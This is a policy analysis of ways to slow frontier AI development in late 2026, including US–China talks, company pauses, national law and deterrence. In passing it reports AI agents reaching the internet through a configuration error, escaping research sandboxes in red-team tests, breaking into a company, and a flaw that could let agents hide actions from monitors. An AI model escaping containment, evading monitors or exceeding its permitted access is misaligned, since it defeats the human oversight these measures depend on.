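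Trump and Xi announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held its first session that month during a round of trade consultations. The trade talks gave the two sides a convenient place to meet, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI dialogue.

Presidents Trump and Xi promised little at first. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

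The US and Chinese governments had planned another exchange for November. As of 17 November, they had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the exchange to cover safety checks before companies release advanced models. China's public summary did not mention such checks.

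Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Two results became public, both through the American side. One was the unwritten agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The two governments would also have to settle which operations count as major and how much a human has to do.

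The other result was a promise of "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Xi's remarks were compatible with the idea. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted him as wanting the two countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI.

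The November exchange did not visibly limit anyone's AI development, but it showed that Trump's position could change in about two months, from leaving AI alone to negotiating guardrails. That could matter a great deal if there are three years left, but if there is only one, the negotiators would already need to have a text.

Other American policies work against cooperation with China. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reported Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington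 would test relations. The trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, though Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the incident channel is worth completing first. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would need to require its companies to report serious incidents, agree with the other on a threshold for passing them on, and assign technical staff.

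The experts suggest different thresholds for an alert. Triolo would expect one when an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has in mind serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold gives more warning but could produce too many messages to handle. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Grouping incidents with a common cause would reduce the number of messages, and the governments could start with Chan's threshold while they learned to handle less serious incidents.

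### What companies can do by themselves

A company can stop training a model the day it decides to, without a treaty or a vote. In June 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside their laboratories, then coordinate the pace of development across the industry. Eventually, governments would cooperate worldwide.

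Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that, and Elon Musk posted his agreement, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. None of them had pledged to slow down, though evaluators inside the laboratories would make a later pledge easier to check.

The pauses that companies actually made were short and narrow:

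| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning for models close to release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Its September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and the company repaired the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The security work was useful, but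 even if every developer had stopped for the same 11 days, dangerous AI would have arrived only about 11 days later.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to restart and announced the restart three weeks later. Outsiders could check very little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

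A pause also gains less when rivals continue. If company i would reach dangerous AI after tᵢ months and pauses for hᵢ months, the first such AI arrives after

min(tᵢ + hᵢ) months.

Suppose three companies are 24, 26 and 30 months away. If only the first pauses for six months, the second gets there after 26 months, so the world gains two months. If the first two both pause for six months, the world gains six.

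Short timelines also make cheating more tempting. A company that trains secretly for three months while its rivals pause covers 5% of the remaining distance to dangerous AI if that is five years away, but 25% if it is one year away. Checks would have to catch cheating within weeks, so an annual audit would be too slow.

In September, five state legislators who sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California requested a stricter measure, an independently verified pacing framework. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for the companies to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. Nobody knows how to measure that, so the companies would also have to agree on what ends the slowdown. The legislators could make the framework more credible by writing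 its terms into state law once the companies had accepted them. However, competition law might stop the companies from negotiating it.

### National law and the White House accord

A government can act faster at home than abroad, and it can punish companies that disobey. Aguirre wants every country to license AI systems before developers build and release them, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Companies would be liable for harm, and their executives would be criminally liable for serious harm. He would also halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself.

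Countries that have no leading AI developer can gain some power by excluding companies from their markets. A company could ignore one small market but would lose a lot of revenue if the whole EU shut it out. In September, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control, but they did not commit to shared market rules. A company in a race might also accept the lost sales for a year or two. Exclusion also does nothing about models that a company uses only internally.

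The United States has by far the most influence, because most of the leading developers are American. Trump has said that he won't let American companies build data centres abroad. If he did this, more of the industry would remain subject to American law. Congress could then do much of what Miotti wants without waiting for China. VOA quotes one member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and thinks this cannot wait until 2027.

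The administration has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He later chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

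The accord was quick to sign, and it brought in Meta, whose chief executive did not see the need for a slowdown. But auditors of a company's internal controls check how it manages risk, and a company that manages risk well can still race to develop AI. To gain time, the signatories would have to add a limit on development and let the auditors report violations to the government. The government can already pressure companies through contracts and export licences, as Anthropic found in June. That pressure could enforce a voluntary limit, but officials could also use it to punish companies they dislike.

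A country that slows AI development, like a company that pauses, gives its rivals time to catch up. If American developers are a year ahead, the United States could stop for about a year before a foreign developer caught up. Chip restrictions might lengthen that period, but they would also make it harder to reach the international agreement that has to follow.

### Deterrence between states

If no agreement is possible, countries might deter each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that sees a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps starting with spying and cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. Because each state knows this, none would try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend spelling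 out the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities.

This route needs no treaty, and states could adopt it immediately. But the threat works only if states can see what a rival is doing, roughly agree on what would provoke an attack, and believe that an attack would succeed. The industrial bottlenecks Miotti describes make very large projects easier to see, but a developer that improves its algorithms on existing chips reveals much less.

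Sabotage often delays a programme less than planned. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to a larger secret programme, which inspectors later missed. The Stuxnet computer worm broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009–10, and Iran replaced them within months. An AI model is even easier to restore, since its developer can keep a copy elsewhere.

Repeated attacks also add up to a serious risk of war. Suppose each act of sabotage has a 5% chance of leading to war, and a country has to attack four times a year for three years. The chance of at least one war is then

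1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

The 5% is invented, and well-hidden cyberattacks might carry much less risk. But even at 1% per attack the total would be about 11%.

AI accidents make this worse. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one country could mistake a technical incident for an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese laboratory while the United States and China were threatening each other with sabotage, Beijing might reasonably have treated it as the first strike. Countries that rely on deterrence therefore need the incident channel more than other countries do.

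### How the routes compare

The times in the table assume that the people who have to decide are willing to act.

| Route | Likely time to start | Who it would cover | Enforcement | What it needs from the other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ban | Months for a partial ban | The members, and outsiders they can pressure | Chip controls, sanctions, intelligence | National bans, and a US–China deal |
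| US–China deal | Months to over two years | Most leading developers | Each side's threat to resume | Domestic reporting laws |
| Company pacing | Days to weeks | The companies that join | Mainly reputation, until outsiders can inspect | Legal permission and a government to punish cheats |
| National law | Days for an order, longer for a statute | Companies within one country's reach | Courts, fines and licences | Restraint by rival countries |
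| White House accord | Already signed | Six American companies | No legal force | A limit on development, and laws behind it |
| Deterrence | Immediate | Any project that a rival can find and damage | Sabotage or force | An incident channel and clear red lines |

Company pacing and national law are the best places to start because they need the fewest people to agree, though neither can last long unless China joins. A reasonable sequence would be a short, inspected pause by the leading American companies, a national order to hold them to it, and an offer to extend it if China does the same. This answers part of the objection to Miotti's ban, because the pause can begin before anyone negotiates a worldwide treaty. The weak point is that China could refuse, and the United States would then have to choose between pausing alone and returning to the race.

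### Replacement or first stage?

Fast measures can grow into institutions. In July 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists largely complied, and the following February they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. By June 1976, less than two years after the request, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued official guidelines. The NIH paid for much of the research and could withhold grants from laboratories that broke the rules. In AI, enforcement would have to rely on control over chips or computing power instead.

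In their 1972 strategic arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, also accepted a five-year limit on missile launchers while they negotiated something more permanent. Within seven months they had set up a joint commission on compliance, where officials from both sides could argue about suspicious activity before it became a public dispute.

An open letter from scientists in October 2026 asked for an international body on AI containment and AI incidents. This would be a natural next stage for the US–China channel, and could begin as a small joint office that receives alerts, compares how the two countries define an incident and advises on containment. Other countries could join once it worked. Even this might miss a one-year deadline, since the UN's scientific panel took 22 months, although two governments working from an existing channel could move faster.

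Expanding the office would be harder. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that when a journalist asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough for global AI governance, China's foreign ministry replied that the UN should be the main channel. Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The two governments might agree on an office that reports to both of them but disagree about whether the UN should ever take it over.

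Fast measures can also replace the institutions they were meant to prepare for. A company can cite the White House accord when a legislator proposes binding rules, and a president can cite the incident channel when other countries ask for inspectors. Governments could make this less likely by giving each emergency measure an end date and renewing it only if they had built something specific in the meantime. For example, a one-year pause might be renewable only after each country's inspectors had visited one of the other's data centres.
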